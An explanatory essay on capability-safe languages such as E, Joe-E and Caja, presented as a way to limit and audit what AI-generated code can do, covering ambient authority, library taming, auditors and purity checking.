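# Capability-safe languages as a way to audit code written by AI systems

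## What is a capability-safe language, and why consider one for AI-written code?

A capability-safe language is one in which a piece of code can affect files, network connections or other parts of a program only through references that other code has explicitly given it. Such a reference, called a capability, both identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it, and no program can forge one. (The word here does not refer to what an AI model can do.) In most widely used languages, such as Python and Java, any function can open a file by name or connect to a server, whatever its job. Since the 1990s, security researchers have built several capability-safe languages, including E, Joe-E (a subset of Java) and Caja (a subset of JavaScript). They argued that these languages let a reviewer establish limits on what a program can do without reading all of it. That argument is relevant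 now because AI systems write a large share of new software and people have trouble reviewing it.

### The reviewer's problem

Many software teams have a second person read each change before it enters the product. The author submits the change as a pull request, which the reviewer accepts, rejects or sends back for revision. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that this worked because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it. AI coding agents, which plan, write and test changes with little supervision, now write code faster than senior engineers can read it.

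Estimates of how much code AI systems write depend on who is counting and what they count. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the results. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that figure along with a survey by the company Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gives a figure of 90% for Anthropic, taken from the company's filing to go public. None of these figures covers the whole industry. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported that by October Pichai no longer thought the percentage worth measuring at Google.

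The effect on review is better documented. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed about 700,000 workers at 718 firms and compared early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by the tasks and projects that teams closed, did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a gain above 12%. They attribute the gap to review, because reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. An article on the French site Developpez, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, puts the increase in review time at 49%.

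Reviewers' accounts support this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2026 survey of 2,590 developers at one large multinational company. Among those who could compare with the time before AI tools, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% found it easier. Oversized changes had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. Reviewing a change less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%, and 49% more often met authors who could not explain or justify their own change. Only a few hundred people answered each of these last three questions, all at the same company, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, though the direction probably does. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports another survey,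 sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 45% of 377 engineers and managers named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

One remedy is to have AI systems do the reviewing as well. Newman and colleagues found that 82% of the developers they surveyed had tried this, and most of those asked thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet developers who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. The same blind spot can then lead an agent to write a fault and miss it in review.

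People can't simply read more, either. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees there would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. In *Someone still has to sign it*, Randall points out that reviewers also become less alert as models improve. A reviewer who finds a fault in one change out of twenty stays alert, but if only one in five hundred is faulty, the reviewer comes to expect each change to be clean.

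### Two questions about a piece of code

A reviewer has to find out what code can do as well as whether it does the right thing. Suppose an agent submits a 3,000-line module that turns invoices into PDFs. The reviewer can check the PDFs by running tests, looking at some output and reading the parts that handle awkward cases. Ruling out that the module ever uploads an invoice to a stranger's server takes much more work. In an ordinary language, the reviewer must read every line and every library those lines call, because any of them could open a network connection. Tests help little, since code that uploads invoices only on the first of the month will pass on any other day.

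Capability-safe languages mainly help a reviewer establish what code is able to do. If nobody gives the module a network connection, it cannot upload anything, and the reviewer can confirm this by reading the few lines where the main program creates the module and passes it what it needs. The language does not prevent other kinds of fault, such as a wrong tax rate on the invoice, an endless loop, or misuse of access that the module needs for its job.

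Reviewers have already begun to divide their attention roughly this way. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This shift is safe only if something else catches a module that opens a connection reviewers might miss. Randall's experience suggests giving such jobs to the build tools, because agents follow written instructions less reliably over a long run, while a rule that makes the build fail remains effective. A capability-safe language's checks are rules of this kind. Randall also advises teams to sort changes by risk before reviewing them, and a dependable list of what each module can access would be a good basis for the sorting. In Randall's view, no automatic rule will catch code that is correct but badly designed, so people still have to judge the design.

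### Ambient authority: cp and cat

The reviewer of the invoice module has to read so much because of ambient authority, the power that code has merely by running. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, explain the problem with two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

In the first command, the shell (the program that interprets what the user types) passes `cp` two strings of text. The strings name files but don't give access to them, so `cp` must use the operating system to find and open the files. Since the user could have typed any names, `cp` needs to be able to read and write every file that the user can. Unix allows this by running each program with the full rights of the person who started it. A faulty or malicious `cp` could therefore overwrite any of the user's documents without breaking the system's rules.

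In the second command, the shell opens both files and then passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are small numbers that stand for entries in a table of open files. The operating system keeps a separate table for each process, so the numbers are of no use to any other program. `cat` reads from one descriptor and writes to the other, and it never receives the files' names. On a real Unix system, `cat` also runs with all the user's rights, but it doesn't need them to copy the file. If the operating system took those rights away and left only the two descriptors, `cat` would still work, but `cp` would fail.

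Unix already contains both styles. Miller and Shapiro stress that capability systems differ from Unix more by removing the first style than by elaborating the second. The same is true of programming languages. A Python function that takes a file name resembles `cp`, and one that takes an open file resembles `cat`, but both can also open any other file on the machine, so a reviewer learns little from their arguments. If a language removes the global `open`, a function can use only what it receives as an argument and what it can reach from references it already holds.

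### Capability, authority and the trusted computing base

Miller and Shapiro define a capability as a reference to anything other than plain data. The reference designates an object, carries permission to use it and provides the means of using it, and a program cannot separate these three. A file name only designates a file, without providing permission or the means to use it. The definition excludes plain data because references cannot control access to it. Anyone who can work out a number has it, even if the number is somebody's private key. A password typed into source code is also plain data, so any code that knows it and can reach the service that accepts it can use it.

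A program has permission to act on an object when it holds a direct right of access to it. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice may read the Unix password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file but still no permission. So a diagram of who holds which reference shows present permissions, but authority also depends on how the intermediaries behave. Someone with only the diagram can still work out a cautious limit on authority by answering "could Bob ever read this?" with "no" or "maybe". Reading the code of some intermediaries can turn a "maybe" into a "no".

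An intermediary can also pass on less than it holds. Alice might give Bob an object that lets him read the file but not write to it. Deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one is called attenuation. It needs no special mechanism, because the read-only version is just another object.

Under the principle of least authority, each part of a program should get only the authority its task needs. Solitaire needs to draw in its window, receive the player's clicks and perhaps save a game to a file the player picks. On an ordinary desktop system, it could also search the player's email and sell what it finds. The principle doesn't help with `cp` as long as `cp` receives file names, because its task then requires authority over all the user's files. `cp` can be given less authority only if it receives open files instead.

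A trusted computing base is the code that must be correct for a given security property to hold, so it can differ between properties. When a user copies a file with `cp`, the property that nothing except `bar.txt` is altered depends on the operating system, the shell and `cp` itself. When `cat` runs with its two descriptors and no other rights, this property no longer depends on `cat`, because no fault in it could reach another file. But `cat` must still be correct for `bar.txt` to end up as an exact copy of `foo.txt`, however limited its rights are. In a capability-safe language, the base for the first kind of property consists of the compiler and runtime system, the libraries that deal with the outside world, and whatever code hands out the capabilities in question. The reviewer must read or trust all of this code, which is hopefully much smaller than the whole program.

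### Four ways to obtain a reference

In an object-oriented program, objects (bundles of code and private state) hold references to one another and interact by sending messages along them. An object-capability language is a memory-safe language, meaning one that keeps programs from reaching into arbitrary memory, in which these references are the only source of authority. An object can come to hold a reference in just four ways, and a made-up program of three lines contains them all:

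```
main(template, out, mail):
    formatter = new Formatter(template)
    formatter.run(out)
```

When the program starts, `main` already holds references to a template file, an output file and a mail connection (initial conditions). `main` then creates a formatter and receives the only reference to it (parenthood). As part of creating the formatter, `main` gives it a reference to the template (endowment). In the last line, `main` sends the formatter a message containing a reference to the output file, which it can do because it holds references to both objects (introduction).

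The formatter does not have the mail connection. As long as `main` does not pass it on later, and neither the template nor the output file gives access to it, no code in the formatter can send an email, regardless of the formatter's length or author. But `main` could still email text that the formatter returns, so the formatter may have some authority over what is sent without having permission to use the mail connection. A reviewer worried about leaks therefore has to read `main` too.

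Miller and Shapiro sum up the rules in the phrase "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two groups of objects have no reference between them, and no third party can reach both to introduce them, they stay disconnected. The guarantee fails if a language allows a fifth way to get a reference. C++ does, because a program can turn a guessed integer into a pointer. Java and Smalltalk have global variables that unrelated objects can use to pass references to each other without an introduction. The designers of E could leave such features out from the start, while those of Joe-E and Caja had to remove them from languages already in use.

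### From operating systems to E

Capabilities began in operating systems, where Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed them in "Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations" (1966) and systems such as KeyKOS and EROS later implemented them. James Morris's "Protection in Programming Languages" (1973) examined how language features could protect one part of a program from malfunctions in another. Miller and Shapiro list Morris among several people who had noticed by then that capabilities, objects and the functions of the lambda calculus (the mathematical theory behind languages such as Scheme) follow the same rules. Dean Tribble and Jonathan Rees worked out the correspondence explicitly in the mid-1990s, and the first version of E appeared in 1997.

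Security theorists had meanwhile published proofs that capability systems could not enforce some basic policies, such as withdrawing a right after granting it. Miller and Shapiro replied in 2003 that the theorists had modelled only the arrangement of permissions and assumed every program was hostile, which left out programs written to limit access. If Alice gives Bob a forwarding object instead of the file itself, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off, she can withdraw Bob's access whenever she likes. Miller and Shapiro wrote such programs in a subset of the language E. The full language also lets objects on different computers hold references to one another through a cryptographic protocol, even when the machines' owners do not trust each other, though the guarantees are somewhat weaker than on a single machine.

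## How do E and Joe-E remove hidden authority from a program?

Code can get authority just by using a name. For example, Java code can use the name `System.out` to get an object connected to the outside world without being passed one. Some language features also give code authority, such as those that let it read another object's private fields. Mark Miller and several collaborators designed E without such names or features. Joe-E is based on Java, which has both, and forbids them case by case.

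### How E loads a module

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis about E, calls the component that turns a module's source text into a running object the loader. The loader takes the code and a table that gives a value for every name the code uses but does not define. If the code uses `outFile`, it gets whatever object the table lists under `outFile`. The new object starts with only the references in the table, and only the loader's caller receives a reference to the new object. Miller calls this property loader isolation. It lets a programmer run code that nobody has read and withhold any power from it by leaving that power out of the table.

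A loader breaks this property if it recognizes what Miller calls magic names, which it connects to some source of authority regardless of what the table contains. Java has this problem because a custom class loader can decide what most imported names mean but cannot replace certain system classes, some of which give authority. E's loader also has a few magic names, such as `true` and `throw`. None of them gives authority, so Miller considers them mostly harmless, though still a flaw to fix.

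*Proposal* (Miller, 2003), a message to the developers of a Smalltalk system called Squeak, describes how E programs are usually arranged. Modules live in `.emaker` files and all start with the same table, the safe scope, so programmers don't have to fill in a table by hand for each one. The safe scope holds only objects that never change and that can neither affect nor observe the outside world. A module can import other modules without gaining authority, because they start with the safe scope too. The program's starting point, in a `.e` file, runs in a privileged scope that contains all of the user's authority.

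In this style, a much simplified version of the invoice module might look like this:

```
# invoiceAuthor.emaker
def invoiceAuthor(templateText, outFile) {
    def invoice {
        to write(customer, total) {
            outFile.setText(templateText + customer + total)
        }
    }
    return invoice
}
```

The main program would load and use it as follows:

```
# main.e
def invoiceAuthor := <import:com.example.invoiceAuthor>
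def text := <file:/home/ann/template.txt>.getText()
def invoice := invoiceAuthor(text, <file:/home/ann/out.txt>)
invoice.write("Ms Okafor", 120)
```

In the module, the outer `def` defines a function, the inner `def` defines an object, and `to` introduces each of the object's methods. The function takes two arguments and returns a new object that can use them. E programmers call such a function an author, short for "authorizer", because its parameters list the authority the module needs.

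In the main program, `<file:...>` is shorthand for a request to an object named `file__uriGetter`, which can open any of the user's files. This name is in the privileged scope but not the safe scope. If someone later adds `<file:/home/ann/mail>` to the module, E normally rejects the module because `file__uriGetter` is undefined there.

The main program reads the template itself and passes on only the text, so the module receives a single capability, the output file. If the main program passed `file__uriGetter` instead, the module could open everything Ann owns. Miller suggests that before writing such a line, a programmer ask whether the module really needs this much authority and whether it deserves that much trust. If it needs the authority but doesn't deserve the trust, the programmer should probably find another module. The main program may also be able to pass a substitute for `file__uriGetter`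 that accepts the same requests but opens only the files in one folder, because the module uses whatever object it is given under that name.

Everything in the privileged scope belongs to the trusted computing base for all of the user's interests, so ideally the code there only imports modules, divides up the user's authority and gives each module its share. Miller illustrates this with a hypothetical email program, CapMail, which needs the address book and a connection to the mail server. Its startup code has no reason to give either one to the math library. E does not enforce this practice. A lazy programmer can pass `file__uriGetter` to every module, but a reviewer can then see the excess authority in the main program.

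### How an E object proves what it is

Sometimes a program receives an object that it did not create and needs to know what the object could do. The recipient may want to be sure, for example, that a tax rate from someone else's module is only information, with no hidden connection back to that module. E lets the definition of an object name one or more auditors, which are objects that inspect the definition:

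```
def makeRate(country :String, percent :int) {
    def rate implements Data {
        to getCountry() { return country }
        to getPercent() { return percent }
    }
    return rate
}
```

When E reaches the inner definition, it passes the parsed source code of `rate` to the auditor `Data`. `Data` approves a definition only if the resulting objects convey information and no authority, which requires that neither they nor anything they refer to can ever change. `rate` uses a string and an integer from its surroundings, and no code can reassign them because E variables are fixed unless declared with `var`. Each approved object carries a mark, so another programmer can declare a parameter as `r :Data` and E will check every value passed to it for the mark. If `rate` also held a reference to the output file, `Data` would not approve it and the check would fail.

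The recipient learns that the object has the property without seeing the object's source code, which only the auditor inspects. Programmers can write auditors for other properties too. Monte, a later language, has the same mechanism. *Auditors*, part of Monte's documentation, describes an auditor called `DeepFrozen`, which proves that an object is immutable and that everything it refers to is also `DeepFrozen`.

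Some auditors, called stamps, approve every definition they receive, so a stamp proves something only if few people can use it. In one of Miller's examples, Max sells a calculator program to Cassie, who wants to be sure that it cannot send her financial data back to him. Both rely on a short E function that accepts only program text, wraps it in a factory object and applies a stamp that no other code can apply. Cassie checks the stamp, then uses the factory to create the calculator, supplying the table of names herself. The calculator's only connections are the ones she provides, and Max never has to show her the source code. The argument covers only communication defined by the language's rules, not leaks through channels such as timing.

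The auditor system was less mature than the rest of E. Miller's thesis leaves open how best to apply it and what properties it can check. In E's public bug tracker on SourceForge, *Need a practical & POLA auditing protocol* (2005) describes the Java version as experimental and impractical, and reports that the Common Lisp version violated least authority. *Auditor protocol is insecure* (2005), from the same month, records a security flaw. Both entries are still open. The loader's guarantees do not depend on auditors, but a flaw in the auditor protocol could undermine any check that does.

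### What Joe-E forbids

Java already has much of what an object-capability language needs, because programs can't forge references and objects can hide their contents in private fields. *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) showed how to get the rest solely by forbidding some of what Java allows. Every Joe-E program is an ordinary Java program that also passes the checks of a tool called the verifier. Joe-E's rules fit the Java of that time, and a current version would need to cover features added since, such as lambda expressions.

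A Java class can declare native methods, whose bodies are machine code, usually compiled from C or C++. That code can read and write any memory in the process, so it can create a reference to an object it was never given. Joe-E code cannot define native methods.

In Java, static fields belong to a class rather than to any one object, so they act as global variables through which unrelated objects can pass each other references. Declaring a field `final` doesn't prevent this if the field holds a list, because `final` fixes which list the field refers to but not what the list contains. Joe-E therefore requires static fields to be final and to have an immutable type. This allows a table of constants but rules out a shared cache. A programmer who needs the cache can put it in an object and pass a reference to the code that uses it. Miller thinks that most of Joe-E's prohibitions, including this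 one, don't stop programmers from doing anything of interest.

Java's reflection library lets a program inspect and use classes while it runs, and it can switch off the protection of private fields. Suppose an object keeps a file in a private field and offers only a method for reading it. Any code holding the object could use reflection to take out the file and write to it, defeating the attenuation. Joe-E prevents programs from bypassing private fields this way and provides a safe wrapper for other uses of reflection.

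**Finalizers.** Joe-E code cannot define finalizers. In Java, a programmer can give an object a `finalize` method, which the garbage collector calls before reclaiming the object's memory once the program can no longer reach it. Mettler and colleagues give the example of a class called `OddInt`, whose constructor throws an exception when it receives an even number. An attacker writes a subclass that defines `finalize` and passes 0 to the constructor. The exception leaves a half-built object that nothing refers to. When the garbage collector later calls `finalize`, the attacker's method saves the object in a field. The attacker now has an `OddInt` containing 0, the value Java gives to an integer field that no code has set. Every line of `OddInt` is correct, but a reviewer who read only that class would wrongly conclude that it could never hold an even number.

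Java uses the class `Error` for serious failures such as running out of memory, and `Exception` for problems that programs routinely handle. Joe-E's verifier rejects every `catch` clause that could catch an `Error`, so no Joe-E code runs after one. Suppose a ledger object removes an entry from one list and then adds it to another. If memory runs out between the two steps, the entry is in neither list. An attacker can cause this by using up memory, or by nesting function calls until little space remains for more, and then calling the ledger. If the attacker's code could catch the resulting `Error`, it could keep using the damaged ledger. Joe-E prevents this, although the attacker can still make the program stop.

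Joe-E bans the `finally` keyword because Java runs the code in a `finally` clause however the block before it ends, even if it ends with an Error. Such a clause would give the attacker another chance to use the damaged ledger. It could also replace the Error with an ordinary exception, which the attacker's code could then catch. The ban is inconvenient because programmers use `finally` for cleanup, such as closing a file. In Joe-E, they instead have to catch `Exception` and make sure the cleanup happens on both the normal path and the failing one. Mettler and colleagues did not find this a serious problem in their own code, and they came to prefer the version they used, in which a second failure while closing the file cannot hide the first.

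**Exceptions that carry capabilities.** Suppose three classes, Alice, Bob and Chuck, come from different programmers. Bob holds a capability that Alice must not get. Alice calls Bob, and Bob passes the capability to Chuck, which needs it for some task. Chuck then throws an exception with the capability stored in one of its fields. Bob has no `catch` clause for it, so the exception travels on to Alice, which catches it and takes out the capability. Chuck's programmer may have meant no harm, but a reviewer of Bob's code would see the capability go only to Chuck, with no sign that Alice could receive it. Joe-E requires every exception type to be immutable, so an exception can carry an error message or a number but no capability. Joe-E also has to disable a little-used method in Java's basic exception class that rewrites the record of where the exception arose.

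Some of these rules concern access to the outside world. The rules on finalizers, Errors and exceptions instead prevent code elsewhere in the program from undermining a class that looks correct, so a reviewer can read that class alone and trust what they conclude about it.

### Taming the library

The rules above govern the code that programmers write, but most of Java's ambient authority comes from its standard library. Taming means reviewing the library and allowing only the classes, constructors, methods and fields that respect capabilities. The Joe-E verifier reports an error if a program mentions anything else in the library.

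For example, Java's `File` class has a constructor that takes a string and returns an object the program can use to read, write or delete the file with that name. This constructor amounts to a global `open`, so Joe-E has to exclude it. Joe-E can keep `File` objects, since a reference to one is a reasonable capability for a single file, or for a folder and everything inside it.

But `File` also has a `getParentFile` method, which returns the folder that contains a file. A module given one file could call it repeatedly to reach the root of the file system, and from there every other file, so Joe-E excludes `getParentFile` too.

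A third case, which is harder to spot, is a constructor that takes a folder and a name and returns the file with that name inside the folder. Code that holds a large folder can use it to pass on one small part, which is a natural form of attenuation. But if the folder is `null`, Java's value for "no object", the constructor treats the name as a path that can lead anywhere, so the call `new File(null, "/etc/passwd")` needs no capability. Joe-E blocks this constructor and supplies a wrapper, written in unrestricted Java, that first checks that the folder is not null. Mettler and colleagues describe only that check, but a name such as `../payroll.txt` would also lead out of the folder, so a safe wrapper has to refuse that too.

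Somebody has to make this judgment about every method in a large library whose designers did not have capabilities in mind. One mistake can undo the guarantee for every program that uses the language. Mettler and colleagues call taming "a substantial weakness" of their approach. They checked each method before allowing it and left out those they were unsure of, but they think they may still have allowed something unsafe. A security review of the DarpaBrowser, a web browser written in E, had already found several unsafe methods that E's own taming list allowed by accident.

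Their caution left Joe-E with a library large enough for useful programs but much smaller than Java programmers are used to. Developers can extend the list themselves, which Mettler and colleagues consider risky without close attention to the pitfalls. A reviewer therefore needs to know which list a program was checked against and who has added to it. When a new version of Java adds a method, that method stays forbidden until someone allows it, but the verifier will not detect a change in how an already allowed method behaves.

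### Immutable types and the verifier

Several of Joe-E's rules depend on knowing which types are immutable. Programmers declare this with a marker called `Immutable`, an interface that contains no methods. In Joe-E, the tax rate from the E example could look like this:

```
final class TaxRate implements Immutable {
    private final String country;
    private final int percent;
    TaxRate(String c, int p) { country = c; percent = p; }
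}
```

The verifier accepts the claim if every field is final and its type is either primitive, such as `int`, or itself immutable. It treats some library classes, including `String`, as if they had the marker, because Joe-E cannot change Java's own library. Even a final field causes an error if its type is `StringBuilder`, which holds editable text, or an ordinary Java array, which is always mutable. Joe-E has its own `ImmutableArray`, which checks its elements when a program creates it.

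The verifier treats a class as immutable only if the programmer declares it so. If the programmer removes `implements Immutable` from `TaxRate`, the verifier treats the class as mutable, even if nothing else changes. Mettler and colleagues chose this rule so that programmers could predict what would pass. Joe-E's verifier checks code before the program runs, while E's `Data` auditor enforces much the same property at run time. E programmers can also add their own auditors, but adding a check to Joe-E requires changing the verifier.

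The verifier also examines each source file separately. Its rules concern only the declarations and names in a file, so it does not trace how values move through the whole program. This keeps the work manageable for large programs, and adding a new file does not invalidate the checks on unchanged files. Programmers run the verifier inside Eclipse, a Java editor, which marks violations like compilation errors.

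Chip Morningstar's earlier attempt at a Joe-E checker worked on bytecode, the compiled form of Java programs. Miller explains that Mettler and Wagner moved to source code because Java's runtime system accepts bytecode that does things no Java source code can express, and Joe-E would have had to forbid many of them itself. Source code is also easier for a person to reason about. But a verifier that checks source code has to account for code that the compiler adds silently. When a program joins an object to a piece of text, for example, the compiler inserts a call to the object's `toString` method. The taming list forbids some versions of `toString`, so the verifier has to detect this call even though it does not appear in the source. A mistake there could let forbidden code through. Mettler and colleagues wrote more than 300 tests to look for such mistakes, but the verifier remains part of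 the trusted computing base.

### Reading purity from a signature

A Joe-E method gets its capabilities only through its arguments and the object it belongs to. Its signature, which gives its name and the types of its arguments and result, therefore helps to limit its authority. If the arguments and the object contain only text and numbers, the method cannot reach a file.

Finifter, Mettler and colleagues (2008), in *Verifiable functional purity in java*, took this reasoning further and asked when a signature shows that a method is a pure function, meaning one that has no side effects and whose result depends only on its inputs. Take this method:

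```
static int tax(int amount, TaxRate rate)
```

To have a side effect, `tax` would need to change something that existed before the call or send something to the outside world. It cannot change its arguments, which are immutable, or any static field, because Joe-E makes those immutable too. It also has no capability for a file or a network connection, so it cannot send anything out.

Showing that `tax` always gives the same result for the same inputs requires a stricter language than ruling out side effects does. Reading the clock changes nothing, but a method that reads it can return a different answer tomorrow. The language therefore has to be deterministic, which means that code cannot observe the time, a random number or anything else that varies unless it receives a capability for it. The ban on catching Errors also helps, because memory runs out at different moments on different machines,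 and code that could catch the Error could act on that difference.

With both parts in place, a reviewer can tell that `tax` is pure without reading its body, even if the body calls hundreds of other methods. A pure method cannot behave like the earlier module that uploads invoices only on the first of the month, because it cannot upload anything or find out the date. If it passes a test on some input, it will compute the same result for that input in use. It can still apply the wrong tax formula to inputs that nobody tested.

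*Purity in Java & D* (bearophile, 2010), a post on a D mailing list, quotes a passage in which Finifter and colleagues compare this approach with the language D. In D, programmers marked a function with the keyword `pure`, and it could then call only other pure functions. D was changing quickly, and bearophile warned that the passage was already out of date. A pure method in Joe-E needs no keyword, and it can create a mutable object, call methods that change it, and discard it before returning, because code outside the method cannot observe the changes.

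The approach also works for code of some size. The Joe-E team converted an open-source HTML parsing library, originally more than 10,000 lines of Java, into Joe-E code that is deterministic and free of side effects. The main inconvenience is that even harmless side effects and measurements are off limits to a pure method, such as writing to a log or timing how long it took.

### A new language or part of an old one

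E's designers were free to design the language as they wished, but their users had to learn a new syntax and do without many familiar tools. Mettler and colleagues point out that few new languages have become widely used, because programmers already have so much experience and code in the ones they know. E also still needed taming, because its Java version let E programs use parts of Java's library.

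Joe-E only removes features from Java, so any tool that works on Java, such as a debugger or editor, also works on Joe-E, and a program that passes the Joe-E verifier has exactly the same meaning in Java. This also means that Joe-E's future depends on decisions by the people who run Java. The J-Kernel, an earlier system that added capabilities to Java, used custom class loaders to replace dangerous system classes. Java 1.2 stopped allowing this, and by 2006 Miller reported that the J-Kernel no longer ran.

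The J-Kernel's designers wanted to keep existing Java code usable, so they enforced capabilities only between large sections of a program and did not restrict the code inside each section. Joe-E instead applies its rules to every object, so most existing Java code does not pass the verifier. Mettler and colleagues say that Joe-E is for new code and that they did not aim to make old code easy to convert.

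Joe-E code can still run alongside ordinary Java. A Java application can accept plug-ins written in Joe-E, or its owners can rewrite it one module at a time. The plug-ins cannot exceed the authority that the application gives them. But the Java code can use reflection and everything else that Joe-E forbids, so it can access the Joe-E code's private fields. All of the remaining Java therefore belongs to the trusted computing base. Moving a module to Joe-E reduces the amount of such code, but the rest needs as much review as before.

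Although Joe-E's syntax is familiar, the greatest challenge in using it, according to Mettler and colleagues, is planning which part of a program gets which capability, and few programmers have learned to do this. A program can pass the verifier and still give every module a reference to the user's whole home folder. For teams without this training, Mettler and colleagues suggest that one expert divide the program into modules and design the interfaces between them so that each module gets little authority. Less specialized programmers can then write the modules that are no longer critical to security, and they only have to make sure that their code passes the verifier.

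## What happened when Caja applied the idea to JavaScript?

In about 2007, a team at Google began building Caja (Spanish for "box") for JavaScript, the language that web browsers run. E was a new language and Joe-E is for new code, but Caja had to handle scripts by people who had never heard of capabilities. Mark Miller designed much of Caja after joining Google.

### Scripts from strangers

Websites were then beginning to include small programs written by outsiders, such as a game on a social network or a weather gadget on a personal home page. A browser gives every script in a page the same powers, so a gadget on a webmail page could read or delete the mail. In *Caja*, Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) describe two usual defenses. Most sites removed all scripts from outside material, which Miller and colleagues say will "disinfect the patient but leave a corpse". Others put the outside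 program in an iframe, a page nested inside the main page, which was safe but cut the program off from the rest of the page. Caja's designers wanted gadgets to share a page and exchange objects with other code, but to reach only what the page's owner had given them.

Yahoo adopted Caja for its application platform because it could not assign engineers to read what might be thousands of applications, as West (2008) explains in *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja*. Nagra and Samuel (2010), in *On the (Same) Origin of Scripties*, argue that the larger social networks can neither trust nor police the developers who write for them. Caja therefore aimed to let a site run scripts that nobody there had read, which goes further than making review easier.

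### What made JavaScript hard to restrict

All scripts in a page shared one set of global variables, including `window`, an object through which they could reach everything else in the page. Any code that held an object could also add, replace or delete its properties, including those of built-in objects. For example, every array gets its methods from an object called `Array.prototype`. A script that replaced the `push` method there changed what happened whenever any other script used `push` to add an item to an array.

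The keyword `this` caused more trouble. Inside a method, `this` normally means the object that the method belongs to, but its meaning depends on how the caller makes the call. In a plain function call, it meant the global object:

```
function f() { return this; }
var everything = f();
```

These two lines mention no global variable, yet they give the script the whole page.

A checker that reads a script before it runs also cannot inspect text that the script receives or builds while running. The `eval` function runs any string as a program, and the string may come from anywhere. In an expression such as `item[name]`, the script can build the property's name as it runs, so the checker cannot know which property the script will use.

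Miller and colleagues also list "uncontrolled language growth" as a problem. The JavaScript standard at the time, the third edition of ECMAScript, allowed browser makers to add properties to the core objects and still claim to follow it, and some had added dangerous ones. JavaScript's loop for listing an object's properties often skipped these additions, so a program could not reliably find them. Caja therefore had to deny scripts access to features that its designers did not know about.

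### How Caja ran a script

Caja's core was Cajita ("little box"), a subset of JavaScript without `this`. A Cajita object is a group of functions that share hidden variables:

```
function makeCounter() {
    var count = 0;
    return caja.freeze({
        up: function () { count += 1; return count; },
        down: function () { count -= 1; return count; }
    });
}
```

Only the two inner functions can reach `count`, because it is a local variable of the function around them. The call to `caja.freeze` prevents anyone who holds the counter from replacing those functions. To let a gadget count clicks but never subtract any, a page can give it only the `up` function, which is a simple case of attenuation. Miller and colleagues recommended Cajita for new code and thought it small enough for people to understand its security. The full Caja language restored `this`, with restrictions, because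 many existing scripts used it.

Before a script reached the browser, a translator called the cajoler checked it. The cajoler rejected some features outright, such as `eval` and any name ending in two underscores, which Firefox and Caja used for internal data. It rewrote the rest as JavaScript with checks added. Suppose a gadget contains this line but defines neither `page` nor `city`:

```
page.show(city)
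```

With the names simplified, the cajoler would turn it into something like this:

```
callPub(readPub(IMPORTS, "page"), "show", [readPub(IMPORTS, "city")])
```

Caja turned every name that the gadget did not define into a lookup in `IMPORTS`, an object that the website filled in. `IMPORTS` served the same purpose as the table of names that E's loader uses. A gadget that mentioned `window` got whatever the site had listed under that name, or nothing.

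The functions `readPub` and `callPub` belonged to a library that ran in the visitor's browser. They checked whether outside code was allowed to use a property, and similar functions refused to change frozen objects. These checks ran after the script had assembled any property name from pieces, so the library could examine the complete name. Ordinary JavaScript ignored some forbidden changes and kept running, whereas Caja raised an exception. A script was meant to either behave as it did without Caja or visibly fail, though Miller and colleagues list a few cases where its behavior silently differed.

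The checks slowed programs down. Finifter, Weinberger and Barth timed programs that did little except read or write properties in *Preventing Capability Leaks in Secure JavaScript Subsets* (2010). Cajita slowed these programs by about 20%. With Valija, a Caja translator that accepted more of JavaScript, reading took about 16 times as long as normal and writing 11 times as long. Most real programs do other work too, so they would probably have slowed down less.

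A gadget also has to display something. Browsers represent a page as a tree of connected objects, the Document Object Model (DOM), and a script with access to any one of them can reach the rest of the page. Caja therefore gave scripts replacement objects that passed on only permitted requests. In a discussion published by the web security organization OWASP, Caja's lead, Jasvir Nagra, explained that a script received one region of the page to draw in, a set of functions it could call, and a substitute for `window` that it might treat as the real one.

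Caja applied taming to the browser. Its replacement objects were written in unrestricted JavaScript and held the real DOM objects, so a mistake in one could expose the page. Miller and colleagues compared the replacement objects to device drivers in an operating system and advised sites to keep this code small.

Caja broke the capability rules in two places by letting every script read the clock and generate random numbers without a capability for either. A Caja script, unlike a pure method in Joe-E, could therefore behave differently on a particular date, such as the first of the month.

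### ADsafe: checking without rewriting

At Yahoo, Douglas Crockford took another approach with ADsafe, a JavaScript subset for advertisements. A program called JSLint accepted or rejected each script without changing it. According to Crockford's description, ADsafe's bans included `this`, `eval` and every global variable that could give access to the page, except an object named `ADSAFE`. It also banned expressions such as `item[name]` unless JSLint could verify that the value in brackets was a number. Programmers had to write `ADSAFE.get(item, name)` instead, which Crockford conceded could be annoying (*JSON, ADsafe, and Misty*, 2008).

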